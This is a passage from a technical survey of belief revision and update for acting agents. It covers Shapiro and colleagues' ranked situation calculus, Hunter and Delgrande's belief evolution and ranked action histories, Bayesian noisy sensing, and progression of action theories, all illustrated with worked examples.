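| After dropping | broken, Q | broken, not Q | broken, Q |
| After sensing Q | broken, Q | no longer accessible | broken, Q |

After dropping the object, she knows that it is broken but still doesn't know whether Q is true. After sensing Q, she knows both.

These are the two steps of filtering, except that SR(a, s) depends on the situation in which the action begins. So an action that reads a counter and resets it does not have to be split into two actions.

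### What she remembers and what she learns

Scherl and Levesque wanted knowledge to persist unless something relevant changes, and they wanted the agent to learn nothing from a physical action except its effects. Both properties follow from the axiom.

Suppose the agent knows P in s and does an action a that doesn't affect P. Every situation accessible afterwards has the form do(a, s′), where s′ was accessible before. P was true in s′ and a did not change it, so P is true in do(a, s′). The agent therefore still knows P. The same holds if a senses something, because sensing only removes accessible situations, and P is true in all those that remain.

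If an agent doesn't know P and does a physical action a that is possible in every accessible situation and doesn't affect P, she still doesn't know P afterwards. Before the action, P is false in some accessible situation s′. A physical action has the same sensing result in every situation, so do(a, s′) is accessible after the action, and P is still false there.

The same reasoning extends regression to knowledge. Take actions that are always possible, and let F be any fluent:

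```
physical action a:
Knows(F, do(a, s))  ↔  Knows(γ+ ∨ (F ∧ ¬γ−), s)

sensing Q:
Knows(P, do(senseQ, s))  ↔  (Q(s) ∧ Knows(Q → P, s))
                            ∨ (¬Q(s) ∧ Knows(¬Q → P, s))
```

In the first formula, the expression inside "Knows" on the right-hand side is the right side of F's successor state axiom. By the second formula, if Q is true, she knows P after sensing if and only if she knew beforehand that Q implies P. These formulas therefore reduce a question about what she will know after ten actions to one about what she knows at the start.

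### An agent that cannot be wrong

Scherl and Levesque required every initial situation to be accessible from itself. The successor state axiom preserves this property. If s is accessible from itself and action a is possible there, do(a, s) is also accessible from itself, because s has the same sensing result as itself. The actual situation is therefore always accessible, so whatever the agent knows is true and she can never find out that she was mistaken, though she may be ignorant of some facts.

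One could drop the requirement that the actual situation be accessible and call the result belief instead of knowledge. An agent may then believe that a light is off, because it is off in every accessible situation, when it is actually on. If she looks at the light, she sees that it is on, which rules out every accessible situation. Every statement is trivially true in all accessible situations when there are none, so she believes everything, including contradictions. No later action can make her beliefs consistent again, because new accessible situations come only from old ones.

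Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues (2000), in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, solved this by ranking the situations. They gave each initial situation a number, pl(s), with lower numbers for more plausible situations, and added the axiom

pl(do(a, s)) = pl(s),

so the numbers never change. Their agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible accessible situations. Sensing still removes situations for good. If it removes all the most plausible ones, the next most plausible determine her beliefs.

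### Two rooms

In their main example, there are two rooms, each with a light. The agent has a sensor that detects whether the light is on in the room she is in, and another that detects whether she is in room 1. She is actually in room 2, and both lights are on. Her initial accessible situations have these ranks:

- Rank 0: she is in room 1, and the light there is off.
- Rank 1: she is in room 1, and the light there is on.
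- Rank 2: she is in room 2, and the light there is on. The light in room 1 is on in some of these situations and off in others.

She then does four actions:

| Action | Result | Lowest rank left | Her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 | in room 1, light 1 off |
| sense the light | on | 1 | in room 1, light 1 on |
| sense the room | not room 1 | 2 | in room 2, no opinion on light 1 |
| leave the room | | 2 | in room 1, no opinion on light 1 |
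| sense the light | on | 2 | in room 1, light 1 on |

Her first sensing action gives her a true belief about light 1 for a bad reason, since the sensor was responding to light 2. She loses that belief when she finds out where she is, and regains it after looking at light 1.

After sensing the room, she also believes that she was wrong about it. She is now in room 2 in all the accessible situations, and sensing doesn't move her, so in each of them she was already in room 2 one step earlier. She believed then that she was in room 1. She is certain that she believed this because all accessible situations agree on which situations are accessible, and so on what she believes. This agreement is an initial condition, and the successor state axiom preserves it.

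Leaving the room also changes her belief about where she is, but afterwards she believes that she was in room 2 a moment ago and was right to think so. The agent herself can therefore tell revision from update by comparing what was true in the previous situation with what she believed then.

### Why the ranks stay fixed

Most theories of repeated revision change the plausibility ranking of worlds. In Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's 1997 theory, worlds that conflict with new information become less plausible, but later information can make them more plausible again. Shapiro and colleagues tried several such schemes and had problems with the agent's beliefs about her own beliefs.

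Suppose a light is on in S1 and off in S2. S1 is the actual situation, but S2 is more plausible, and each is accessible from both. After the agent looks at the light, it seems natural for the successor of S1 to give the highest plausibility to situations in which the light is on, and for the successor of S2 to give it to those in which the light is off. In the first successor she would then believe that the light is on, and in the second that it is off. Both successors are accessible, so she would no longer be certain what she believes.

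Alternatively, we could work out the new ranks from the actual situation and use them in both successors. The agent would then believe, before looking, that the light is off and that she will believe it is on after looking. Removing situations while keeping the ranks fixed avoids both problems.

Fixed ranks seem too rigid for an example that they credit to Jim Delgrande. A cat is probably asleep at home, but after someone phones, it is probably awake. Shapiro and colleagues answer that actions in their theory are deterministic, so whether the call wakes the cat depends on a further fluent, such as whether the ringer is loud. They rank the initial situations, from most to least plausible, as follows:

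1. The ringer is loud and the cat is asleep.
2. The ringer is loud and the cat is awake.
3. The ringer is quiet and the cat is asleep.
4. The ringer is quiet and the cat is awake.

At first, the agent believes that the cat is asleep, and after phoning she believes that it is awake. If she checks the ringer before calling and finds it quiet, she believes that the cat sleeps through the call. This requires her to have a belief about the ringer, which seems reasonable because without one nobody would expect a call to wake the cat.

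### Which postulates hold

To compare their theory with AGM revision, Shapiro and colleagues defined revising by φ as doing an action that senses φ and changes nothing else. Sensors in the theory are always accurate, so the revision is defined only if φ is true. In 2000 they proved that it satisfies AGM postulates 1 to 4 and 6. Schwering and Lakemeyer report in *A Semantic Account of Iterated Belief Revision in the Situation Calculus* (2014) that the 2011 version of the theory satisfies all eight postulates except postulate 5, which requires that consistent information never lead to contradictory beliefs. Postulate 5 fails if φ is false in every accessible situation. But if the actual situation is accessible, an accurate sensor can never rule it out, so the agent's beliefs stay consistent.

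Shapiro and colleagues treat an update by φ as a physical action that always makes φ true, and they proved that such actions satisfy U1, U3 and U4. U2 fails because the action may have other effects. For example, an action that turns on the lamp and closes the door still closes the door when the lamp is already on. They did not prove U5 or U7, which compare updates by different formulas, because these updates are different actions in their theory and nothing requires their effects to be related. The theory is consistent with the idea behind U8, since a physical action moves each situation forward separately and leaves the ranks unchanged.

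Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for successive revisions, and the theory satisfies three of them. The fourth concerns information that contradicts an earlier piece, such as learning that the light is on and then that it is off. This can't occur when the sensors are accurate and nothing happens in between, so the postulate doesn't apply.

### Where the ranks come from

Someone has to supply the initial ranks, and it is unclear whether a situation should have rank 33 or 37. Shapiro and colleagues therefore used conditionals, where φ ⇒ ψ means that ψ is true in the most plausible accessible situations in which φ is true. In the two-room example, "light 1 is on ⇒ she is in room 1" places rank 1 before rank 2.

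Many rankings can satisfy the same conditionals, and some give different answers. To derive that the agent ends up with no opinion about light 1, Shapiro and colleagues had to add negated conditionals to specify that she does not hold certain conditional beliefs.

Schwering and Lakemeyer solved this with an operator they called only-believing. It means that the agent believes the listed conditionals and nothing beyond what they lead to, and they proved that this always determines exactly one ranking. The procedure, which resembles Judea Pearl's System Z for default reasoning, is:

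1. Read each φ ⇒ ψ as an ordinary "if φ then ψ", and give rank 0 to every state that satisfies them all.
2. Drop each conditional whose φ is true in some state ranked so far.
3. Give the next rank to the remaining states that satisfy the conditionals still on the list, and return to step 2.

Their version of the two rooms has three conditionals:

```
True          ⇒  light 1 off and in room 1
light 1 on    ⇒  in room 1
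in room 2     ⇒  light 2 off
```

Two of the eight states satisfy all three conditionals and get rank 0. In both, she is in room 1 with light 1 off. We drop the first conditional because its antecedent, "True", holds in these states. The other two conditionals remain because their antecedents are false in both states. Three more states satisfy the remaining conditionals and get rank 1: the two in which she is in room 1 with light 1 on, and the one in which she is in room 2 with both lights off. We can then drop the remaining conditionals, and the last three states get rank 2. This ranking leads to the same beliefs as before at every step, without negated conditionals. In first-order logic, however, the procedure depends on questions that no program can always answer.

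### Counting abnormalities

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2018), in *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, point out that under only-believing, an agent who loses one belief can also lose an unrelated one. Suppose she only-believes "True ⇒ P" and "True ⇒ Q". States in which P and Q are both true get rank 0, and all others get rank 1. If she learns that P is false, she moves to rank 1 and loses her belief in Q as well. Only-believing also allows at most one more rank than there are conditionals, so it can't express that a conspiracy of n people is always more plausible than one of n + 1.

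They return to McCarthy's abnormality predicates, but compare situations by the *number* of abnormalities instead of by inclusion. The agent's initial knowledge might be

(¬Ab1 → P) ∧ (¬Ab2 → Q),

and she believes whatever is true in the accessible situations with the fewest abnormalities. If she senses that P is false, the best remaining situations have one abnormality, Ab1, and she still believes Q. For the conspiracy, each person involved counts as one abnormality. Even if everyone is a conspirator, she suspects only the people who have been exposed.

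Abnormalities can also have priorities, so that one of higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones. In another of their examples, a light is on exactly when its switch is up and the bulb has not burnt out. The switch is up, but the bulb has burnt out. The agent considers it abnormal for the switch to be down and more abnormal for the bulb to have burnt out:

| Action | Her beliefs |
|---|---|
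| none yet | switch up, bulb working, light on |
| senses that the light is off | switch down, bulb working |
| flips the switch up | switch up, bulb working, light on |
| senses that the light is off | switch up, bulb burnt out |

Her first explanation is wrong, but by acting on it she gets the evidence she needs to correct it. However, counting requires the modeller to accept that any n + 1 abnormalities are less plausible than any n of the same priority, which Klassen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

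In the original theory, the agent knows every action that has happened. If she believed a lamp was on, did nothing to it and now finds it off, she can only conclude that she had been wrong. Steven Shapiro and Maurice Pagnucco allowed for unseen events in 2004, but their agent assumed that as few as possible had occurred. Klassen and colleagues let events add or remove abnormalities. The accessible situations include histories with unseen events, and the agent compares how abnormal the situations are at the ends of these histories. If rain is less abnormal than a flood, an agent who sees wet ground believes that it has rained. She can also believe that something has happened without observing anything. For example, if she knows that there was money lying in the street, which is abnormal, and that a theft would remove the abnormality, she believes that someone has already taken it.

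## Belief change over transition systems, 2005 to 2015

In the theory of Shapiro and colleagues, an agent can discover that she was mistaken and still have a consistent account of what she has done, because every situation she considers includes its own history. Transition systems have only states and arrows, without these histories. By 2001 some of the action languages that describe them had sensing actions, but their agents could only be ignorant, not mistaken. One way to allow for mistakes is to add an operation for belief revision, so that the agent progresses her belief state when she acts and revises it when she observes something. In 2005 Hunter and Delgrande showed in *Iterated Belief Change* that this method can fail after a single action and a single observation.

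### Updating and then revising

Hunter and Delgrande define update by an action instead of a formula. For a belief state b and an action a,

b ⋄ a = prog(b, a).

Update is then progression, and Lang found that update by a formula is a special case of it. They identify an observation o with the set of states S(o). They assume that actions are deterministic, that an action leaves a state unchanged if the system lists no effect there, and that the agent knows which actions have happened. For revision, they allow any operation that satisfies the AGM postulates. One such operation uses the Hamming distance between two states, which is the number of fluents on which the states differ. The revised belief state contains the states in S(o) that are nearest to some state in the initial belief state b.

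Their example extends Moore's litmus test. The paper may now be plain white paper, which stays white in any liquid. The fluents are red, blue, acid and litmus, which give 16 states, and the liquid is a base if it is not an acid. These are the arrows for dipping the paper when it is white:

```
litmus, base, white   --- dip --->   litmus, base, blue
litmus, acid, white   --- dip --->   litmus, acid, red
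plain,  base, white   --- dip --->   plain,  base, white
plain,  acid, white   --- dip --->   plain,  acid, white
```

Dipping leaves the other 12 states, in which the paper already has a colour, as they are.

The agent believes that she is holding white litmus paper and has no opinion about the liquid. She dips the paper, looks at it and sees that it is still white. After the update, her belief state is {(litmus, base, blue), (litmus, acid, red)}. The paper is white in neither, so revision has to choose among the four white states:

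| White state | Distance from (litmus, base, blue) | Distance from (litmus, acid, red) | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| litmus, base | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| litmus, acid | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| plain, base | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| plain, acid | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two states with white litmus paper are nearest, so she concludes that she has dipped litmus paper and that it is white. The transition system does not allow this, because dipping turns white litmus paper red or blue, and no arrow for dipping ends in either state.

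The revision satisfies all the AGM postulates but gives the wrong answer because it compares the white states only with her present beliefs and ignores which states dipping can lead to. Another AGM operation, with a different plausibility ordering, might happen to give the right answer here. In the fuller version of their paper, Hunter and Delgrande argue that the method would still be unsound, since nothing in it guarantees that its result is possible.

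One could instead record the history in the state, with a fluent "dipped" and a law that dipped litmus paper is never white. This excludes the bad states, but it creates a tie under Hamming distance. Dipped plain white paper and undipped white litmus paper each differ from her predictions in two fluents, so she would no longer be sure that she had dipped the paper.

### Five properties

Hunter and Delgrande listed five properties that any method should have when an observation follows a sequence of actions. Let ā be the sequence, prog(b, ā) the belief state she predicts, prog(All, ā) the set of states that ā can lead to from any state at all, and N her belief state after observing o:

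| | Property | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | If prog(All, ā) ∩ S(o) is not empty, N ⊆ S(o) | She believes the observation if the actions allow it. |
| P2 | If prog(All, ā) ∩ S(o) is empty, N = prog(b, ā) | She ignores an observation that the actions rule out. |
| P3 | prog(b, ā) ∩ S(o) ⊆ N | She keeps every predicted state that fits the observation. |
| P4 | If prog(b, ā) ∩ S(o) is not empty, N ⊆ prog(b, ā) ∩ S(o) | If any predicted state fits, she considers no others. |
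| P5 | N ⊆ prog(All, ā) | She considers only states that the actions can lead to. |

P3 and P4 amount to filtering whenever the observation fits her predictions. In the litmus test, updating and then revising violates only P5.

The five properties do not determine what she should believe when she is surprised. In the litmus test, they allow her to conclude that the paper is plain and the liquid is an acid, though she has no evidence about the liquid. They even allow her to end up with an empty belief state.

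### Belief evolution

When the paper stays white, the agent learns that it was not litmus paper even before she dipped it. Hunter and Delgrande therefore revise the initial belief state and then apply the actions to the result. They call this operation belief evolution.

Suppose that she does actions a₁ to aₙ and makes an observation after each, o₁ to oₙ. Let preᵢ be the set of initial states from which the actions a₁ to aᵢ lead into S(oᵢ). Then

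b₀ = b * (pre₁ ∩ … ∩ preₙ)

bᵢ = prog(b₀, a₁ … aᵢ).

The result is a series of belief states, b₀ to bₙ, which represents what she *now* believes about each moment. It isn't a record of what she believed at the time. For the litmus test, the calculation has three steps:

1. The initial states from which dipping leads to white paper are (plain, base, white) and (plain, acid, white).
2. Each of these differs in one fluent from a member of the initial belief state, so revision keeps both.
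3. Dipping leaves both unchanged.

She now believes the paper is plain and always was, and still has no opinion about the liquid. Step 1 corrects the error. The states with white litmus paper fit the observation but are not in the observation's pre-image, because dipping would have coloured the paper. The order of the steps also guarantees P5 in general, since the last step follows the arrows of the transition system.

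If the paper turns red instead, revision keeps only the initial state (litmus, acid, white), so she concludes that the liquid was already an acid before she dipped the paper. Updating first and then revising would also give her the right belief about the present, because the two methods differ only when the observation contradicts her predictions.

Hunter and Delgrande proved that belief evolution has all five properties. The key step for P3 and P4 is that if some state in b leads to the observation, then b and the pre-image share at least one state. AGM postulates 3 and 4 then require the agent to keep exactly the shared states.

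### Observations that conflict

If some of the observations are wrong, there may be no initial state from which the actions lead to all of them, in which case the intersection of the pre-images is empty. Hunter and Delgrande rank the observations by reliability and discard some of them. If no two have the same rank, this amounts to going through them from most to least reliable and keeping each one that is consistent with the actions and the observations already kept. If several have the same rank, there may be more than one way to restore consistency, and a cautious agent can combine the resulting initial belief states.

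By default, they count later observations as more reliable. Suppose that a bird is red, yellow or black, and that the agent believes it is red. She then makes some observations while nothing changes:

- She observes "black" and then "red or yellow". The observations conflict, so she discards "black". Her original belief fits the other observation, and she again believes that the bird is red.
- She observes "black", then "yellow or black", then "red or yellow". She keeps the last two, which together imply that the bird is yellow.

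She learns nothing new when she observes "yellow or black", because she already believes that the bird is black. In 1995, Daniel Lehmann had proposed a postulate under which dropping such a redundant observation never affects later beliefs. Belief evolution violates this postulate with good reason, because the observation becomes informative once she has discarded "black". It does satisfy all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for successive revisions, whichever AGM operation it starts from.

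The preference for later observations is harder to defend. Delgrande later wrote in *Considerations on Belief Revision in an Action Theory* that there is no good reason to prefer one observation to another unless they have specific reliabilities. He suggested carrying every observation forward to the present and merging them there with existing methods for combining conflicting information.

### Moving the ranking

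Hunter and Delgrande also described belief evolution in terms of a plausibility ordering. The agent ranks the initial states, and each action moves the ranks along its arrows. In the litmus test, with Hamming distance from the initial belief state as the rank, dipping has this result:

| State after dipping | Initial states that lead to it, with ranks | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| litmus, base, blue | litmus, base, white (0); litmus, base, blue (1) | 0 |
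| litmus, acid, red | litmus, acid, white (0); litmus, acid, red (1) | 0 |
| plain, base, white | itself (1) | 1 |
| plain, acid, white | itself (1) | 1 |
| litmus, white, with either liquid | none | none |

When she sees white paper, she adopts the lowest-ranked white states, which are the two with plain paper. Hunter and Delgrande proved that, for a single observation after any sequence of actions, the operations defined by such shifted rankings are exactly the belief evolution operations.

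Their definition needs correcting when several states lead to the same one. It counts one state as no less plausible than another if some predecessor of the first is no less plausible than some predecessor of the second. So (plain, base, white) would count as no less plausible than (litmus, base, blue), since each has a predecessor of rank 1. An agent who saw only that the paper was not red would then doubt that it was litmus paper. Delgrande's later version, which the table follows, compares states by their most plausible predecessors.

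Delgrande returned to the subject because belief evolution makes the agent go back to her initial beliefs for every observation. He showed that she can do without them if she carries two things forward, the ranking and the set of states that the actions could have led to:

prog(b * pre, a) = prog(b, a) * (S(o) ∩ prog(All, a)).

The left side is belief evolution, where pre is the pre-image of o under a. On the right, the agent uses the shifted ranking to revise her *present* beliefs by the observed states that the action can produce. In the litmus test, intersecting with prog(All, dip) removes the two states with white litmus paper. This intersection is the only step missing from updating and then revising.

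Suppose that computing an action's effects, its pre-image or a revision each counts as one operation. For n actions with an observation after each, belief evolution takes n(n + 2) operations and Delgrande's method takes 3n, so ten actions take 120 operations and 30 respectively. Delgrande admitted that the comparison is a little misleading, because revision generally takes the most computation and both methods need n revisions. But an agent that runs for a long time also has a practical reason not to store all its past actions.

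### Action languages and the situation calculus

In the older action languages, sensing is filtering. Hunter and Delgrande object that these languages fail the five properties and do not handle the litmus test. Strictly, filtering violates only P2, because it leaves no states when an observation is impossible. It also leaves no states in the litmus test. The properties allow this, but an agent can't use an empty belief state. Neither problem arises if the agent's initial beliefs are true and its observations are accurate, as the designers of these languages assumed.

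In 2007 Hunter and Delgrande, in *An Action Description Language for Iterated Belief Change*, extended an action language so that an agent's initial beliefs can be mistaken. The semantics takes the action history into account when the agent senses something. They translated descriptions in the extended language into logic programs and built a prototype.

The situation calculus of Shapiro and colleagues avoids the error without any change. Hunter and Delgrande proved that when a physical action precedes a sensing action, the agent's final beliefs are those given by belief evolution. The proof assumes that exactly one accessible initial situation corresponds to each state. The result holds mainly because an action does not change the rank of a situation, so removing the situations that conflict with a later observation has the same effect as revising the initial beliefs by the observation's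 pre-image and then applying the action.

Delgrande also explains that in the situation calculus, each situation that results from dipping has only one predecessor, and if the paper was litmus paper there, it is coloured afterwards. There is no situation in which the agent has dipped litmus paper and it is white, so revision can't select one. In a transition system, by contrast, a state contains no information about how the world got there. Delgrande still sees a use for transition systems when an agent doesn't need to reason about earlier moments, because keeping track of less should make them easier to implement and faster.

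Belief evolution has the advantage of allowing observations to conflict, in which case the agent keeps the more reliable one. Observations can't conflict in the theory of Shapiro and colleagues, which assumes that sensors are always right.

### When the agent is wrong about what happened

Belief evolution never revises the action history. *Belief Change in the Presence of Actions and Observations* (Hunter 2006) illustrates the drawback with an example. John turns off his headlights when he parks at work, and later someone tells him that they are on. Either the report is false or he failed to turn them off. In belief evolution, turning the lights off always succeeds, so they cannot be on afterwards. P2 therefore requires him to ignore the report, even if ten more people repeat it.

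The parked car example has the same problem. An owner who returns to an empty space can't conclude that someone took the car. If the history includes parking the car and then waiting, she must reject what she sees. If the history starts after she parked, she concludes that the car was never there.

Hunter and Delgrande removed the assumption in *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations* (2006) by ranking actions as well as states, and developed the idea at length in *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (2015). At each step, every action has a number, which is low if the agent thinks the action likely to have happened, and every state has a number, which is low if the observation at that step supports the state. The initial beliefs count as the observation at step 0. The agent adds up the numbers along each history that the transition system allows and believes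 the histories with the lowest total.

One of their examples resembles John's. Bob's lamp was on, and he believes that he turned it off before leaving his office. The number is 3 for any other action at that step, and 2 for each report that turns out to be false. On his way out, Alice tells him that the lamp is still on, and then Eve tells him the same:

| History | Total after Alice's report | Total after Eve's report |
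|---|---|---|
| He turned the lamp off, and the reports are false | 2 | 4 |
| He did not turn it off, and the reports are true | 3 | 3 |

After Alice's report, he thinks she is mistaken. After Eve's, he believes he left the lamp on. Ordering the events by reliability couldn't give this result, because his memory is more reliable than either report alone but less reliable than both together. The numbers can represent this.

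The method can also add an action that the agent did not know about. Bob leaves a cookie on his desk. He knows that Alice was at the desk at time 1 and Eve at time 2, and he expects neither to touch it. Trent, whom he trusts, then reports that someone has taken a bite:

| History | Total |
|---|---|
| Alice bit the cookie at time 1 | 1 |
| Eve bit it at time 2 | 3 |
| Nobody bit it, and Trent's report is false | 9 |
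| It already had a bite out of it when Bob left | 9 |

Bob concludes that Alice, a close friend with whom he has shared cookies before, bit the cookie. Until Trent's report, the history in which nobody bit the cookie had a total of 0.

The numbers therefore determine which belief an agent gives up when her beliefs conflict. Suppose she believes that a lamp was on, that she flipped its switch, and that it is on now. These beliefs can't all be true. If she is least sure of the initial state, she concludes that the lamp was off before. If she is least sure of what she sees, she concludes that the lamp is now off. If she is least sure of the action, she concludes that she did not flip the switch.

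An observation can also support several states to different degrees. Bob guesses that a gift cost $7, then glances at the receipt and sees what looks like $3. A price of $8 is close to his guess, and an 8 looks like a 3, so he concludes that the gift cost $8, although that was neither his guess nor his reading.

Belief evolution is the special case in which the numbers for wrong actions are too high for any combination of observations to outweigh, and each observation outweighs all less reliable ones combined. Hunter and Delgrande also assign numbers to an action's outcomes, so that an action can fail or have a random result.

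Someone has to supply the numbers, and Hunter and Delgrande suggested deriving them from probabilities with a formula that gives less probable events higher numbers. They claimed that if the steps are independent, the history with the lowest total is always the most probable one. This is true in the cookie example but not in general. Suppose that two histories fit the evidence. The first has steps of probability 0.65 and 0.05, and the second has steps of probability 0.35 and 0.3. The second history is about three times as probable, since the products are 0.0325 and 0.105. But if the remaining probability at the second step, 0.65, belongs to an event that the evidence rules out, their formula gives the first history a total of 27 and the second a total of 34, so the agent believes the less probable history. Using the negative logarithm of each probability would avoid this, because adding logarithms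 corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

Since the numbers at each step are independent, they also can't represent one action making another likely to follow. Hunter and Delgrande proved that, for this reason, some rankings of histories have no equivalent in their framework. Belief extrapolation, a theory by Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, allows such rankings because it ranks whole sequences of states directly. However, it does not represent actions explicitly and has no fixed way to extend a ranking when a new action occurs.

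The agent still has to know what each action does. Suppose her model of the litmus test lacks the fluent "litmus", so that dipping always colours white paper. If the paper stays white, belief evolution makes her ignore what she sees and believe the paper is red or blue. With ranked actions, she can also conclude that she never dipped it, or that the dipping failed. She can't conclude that it is plain paper, because none of her states represents plain paper.

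## Noise, probability and several agents, 1999 to now

Hunter and Delgrande proposed deriving their ranks from probabilities, but an agent can also reason with the probabilities directly. Suppose a robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, and the robot takes many readings, ranging from 2.8 to 3.1. If the robot can only classify situations as possible or impossible, it learns that the distance is between 1.1 and 4.8 metres. Ten more readings of 3 would not narrow this range, although they should make the robot more confident that the distance is close to 3. To represent this confidence, *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) added degrees of belief to Scherl and Levesque's theory of knowledge.

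### Weights and likelihoods

In their theory, p(s′, s) is the weight that the agent in situation s gives to situation s′. Her degree of belief in φ is a ratio:

Bel(φ, s) = total weight of the situations where φ is true / total weight of all situations.

Reiter's successor state axioms require every action to have one definite result, and a noisy action does not. Bacchus and colleagues kept the axioms by treating a noisy action as a choice, outside the agent's control, among deterministic ones that she can't tell apart. When a robot tries to move x units, it performs advance(x, y) for some actual distance y, and it knows x but not y. A sensor reading works the same way, with x as the number on the display and y as the true value. The modeller supplies ℓ(a, s), the likelihood of each such action in each situation. After the agent does a in s, the new weights are

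p(do(a′, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × ℓ(a′, s′)

if she can't distinguish a′ from a and a′ is possible in s′, and 0 otherwise.

This also removes one of the limits that made Reiter qualify his solution with "sometimes". Dropping a fragile object becomes a choice between two actions, drop-break with likelihood 0.8 and drop-not-break with likelihood 0.2. The fluent "broken" still has an ordinary successor state axiom, in which only drop-break makes it true. If an agent believes to degree 0.5 that a cup is fragile, then after dropping it the agent believes to degree 0.4 that it is broken. A coin toss can be treated as a choice between two actions in the same way.

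### Two readings of 11

In their main example, a robot's position is a whole number. Its sensor gives the true position with probability 0.5 and is off by one in either direction with probability 0.25 each. The robot initially thinks that it is probably at 10. It then reads 11 twice:

| Position | Initial belief | Likelihood of reading 11 | After one reading | After two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
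| 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 4/9 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2/7 | 4/9 |
| 12 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/9 |

After the first reading, the weights of 10, 11 and 12 are 1/2 × 1/4 = 4/32, 1/8 × 1/2 = 2/32 and 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Dividing each weight by their total, 7/32, gives the fourth column. Position 10 is still the most likely because its initial probability was so high. After the second reading, 10 and 11 are equally likely.

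In general, for a sensor that changes nothing and depends only on the quantity it measures, the new belief in a value t after reading x is

old belief in t × likelihood of x given t, divided by the sum of these products over all values.

This is Bayes' rule. The observation step of filtering is the special case in which every likelihood is 0 or 1, up to a constant factor. Noisy movement gives a weighted form of progression, in which the new belief in position t is the sum, over all distances y, of the old belief in position t − y multiplied by the likelihood of moving distance y.

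If the robot now moves back exactly 2, reads 9, and moves forward exactly 2, its degrees of belief in positions 10, 11 and 12 become 4/13, 8/13 and 1/13, just as if it had stayed where it was and read 11 a third time. If it then tries to move forward 1 with a motor as unreliable as the sensor, its beliefs spread over the five positions from 10 to 14. Position 12 is the most likely, with probability 21/52. Each further noisy move without a sensor reading spreads its beliefs more.

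Bayes' rule can give the wrong answer if an agent conditions on a fact instead of on having sensed it. Suppose that a room may contain a book and its light may be on, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that the agent can detect the book only if the light is on. Given that the book is there, the probability that the light is on is 1/2, but given that she detected the book, it is 1. The theory gives 1, the correct answer, because it assigns a likelihood to the sensing action in each situation as a whole, including whether the light is on.

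If the initial beliefs and all the errors follow normal distributions, the beliefs stay normal and the agent needs to store only a mean and a variance. Bacchus and colleagues point out that the calculation is then Kalman filtering, a standard method in robotics. Their theory covers only discrete values, so they approximated the normal distributions. Belle and Levesque later extended the theory to continuous values in *Reasoning about Continuous Uncertainty in the Situation Calculus*.

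### Noisy sensors without probabilities

Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, instead adapted the ranked theory of Shapiro and colleagues so that a wrong reading no longer removes the actual situation for good, as it can in the original theory. Their version removes no situations. If m is the highest initial rank, a situation that disagrees with a reading moves up by m + 1. The situations that agree all move down by whatever amount gives the lowest-ranked of them rank 0.

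Suppose that an agent is in room 1 and both lights are off. She considers two situations:

| | Initial rank | Light sensor wrongly reports "on" | Room sensor correctly reports "room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In room 2, both lights on | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| In room 1, both lights off (actual) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the theory of Shapiro and colleagues, the first reading would eliminate the actual situation and the second would eliminate the other, leaving her with none. Here she ends up with the right belief. (Ma and colleagues print 2 and 1 where their axiom gives 3 and 2, but the order is the same.)

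The weakness of this rule is that the agent always believes the latest reading, since only situations that agree with it can have rank 0. If she is unsure only whether a light is on, and her sensor reports "on" ten times and then "off", she believes that it is off. The situation with the light on now has rank m + 1, the same as after one "on" and one "off", so the ranks don't record how many times the sensor reported "on". Bayesian weights would still strongly favour "on".

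This helps to explain the modest guarantee that Ma and colleagues prove for sensors that often fail. If a fixed series of accurate readings would identify the actual situation, the fraction of the time that an agent who keeps repeating the series has the right beliefs is at least the product of the sensors' accuracies. For three readings that are each 90% accurate, this minimum is 0.729. An agent who added up the evidence could do much better.

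### Why a robot must move its beliefs forward

Regression can answer questions about probabilities too. Belle and Levesque, in *Regression and Progression in Stochastic Domains*, give the example of a robot whose distance from a wall is equally likely to be anything between 2 and 12. After the robot moves 2 units away, its belief that the distance is at most 5 equals its initial belief that the distance was at most 3, which is 0.1. If its sonar then reads 8, regression turns this into a reading of 6 before the move.

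Regression works well for a few actions. But a robot that acts once a second performs 86,400 actions a day, and it would have to take every question back through all of them. Progression avoids this, but the description it produces must be quick to compute and query, and must not grow much from one action to the next, as Liu and Lakemeyer (2009) explain in *On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond*.

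Lin and Reiter (1997), in *How to Progress a Database*, showed that even writing it down can be a problem. Take a theory with one fluent F, and let R stand for the things that had the property F before the action. The new description is

∃R [ the old description, with R in place of F ∧ ∀x (F(x) ↔ γ+ ∨ (R(x) ∧ ¬γ−)) ],

where γ+ and γ− also refer to R. In words, there was some earlier state of affairs that fits the old description and from which the action leads to the present one. If F is a simple fluent such as "the lamp is on", this amounts to forgetting its old value, which takes two copies of the formula. If F is a property of unlimited numbers of objects, ∃R ranges over all possible sets of objects. That takes second-order logic, for which no proof procedure is complete, and Lin and Reiter proved that in some cases no first-order description is equivalent.

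They also considered keeping only the first-order consequences for the new situation, and conjectured that this could lose information. Vassos and Levesque proved the conjecture in *On the Progression of Situation Calculus Basic Action Theories* (2008), but also showed that this weaker description answers a large class of questions correctly.

### Where first-order logic is enough

The simplest case is STRIPS, with its add and delete lists. Liu and Lakemeyer proved that first-order logic also suffices to describe the updated state whenever an action changes only facts about the objects it names. For example, moving block A from B to C can change whether B and C are clear, whether A is on B or on C, and A's height. The program has to forget the old values of only these five facts, so finitely many copies of the description are enough.

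Suppose that initially every clear block is at an even height, and that A and C are clear. Moving A from B to C makes this law false, because A is still clear but now stands on C, so its height is odd. Progression replaces the law with a corrected one, which says that C and every clear block other than A and B are at even heights. The new law excludes B because B was covered before the move, so the original law did not apply to it.

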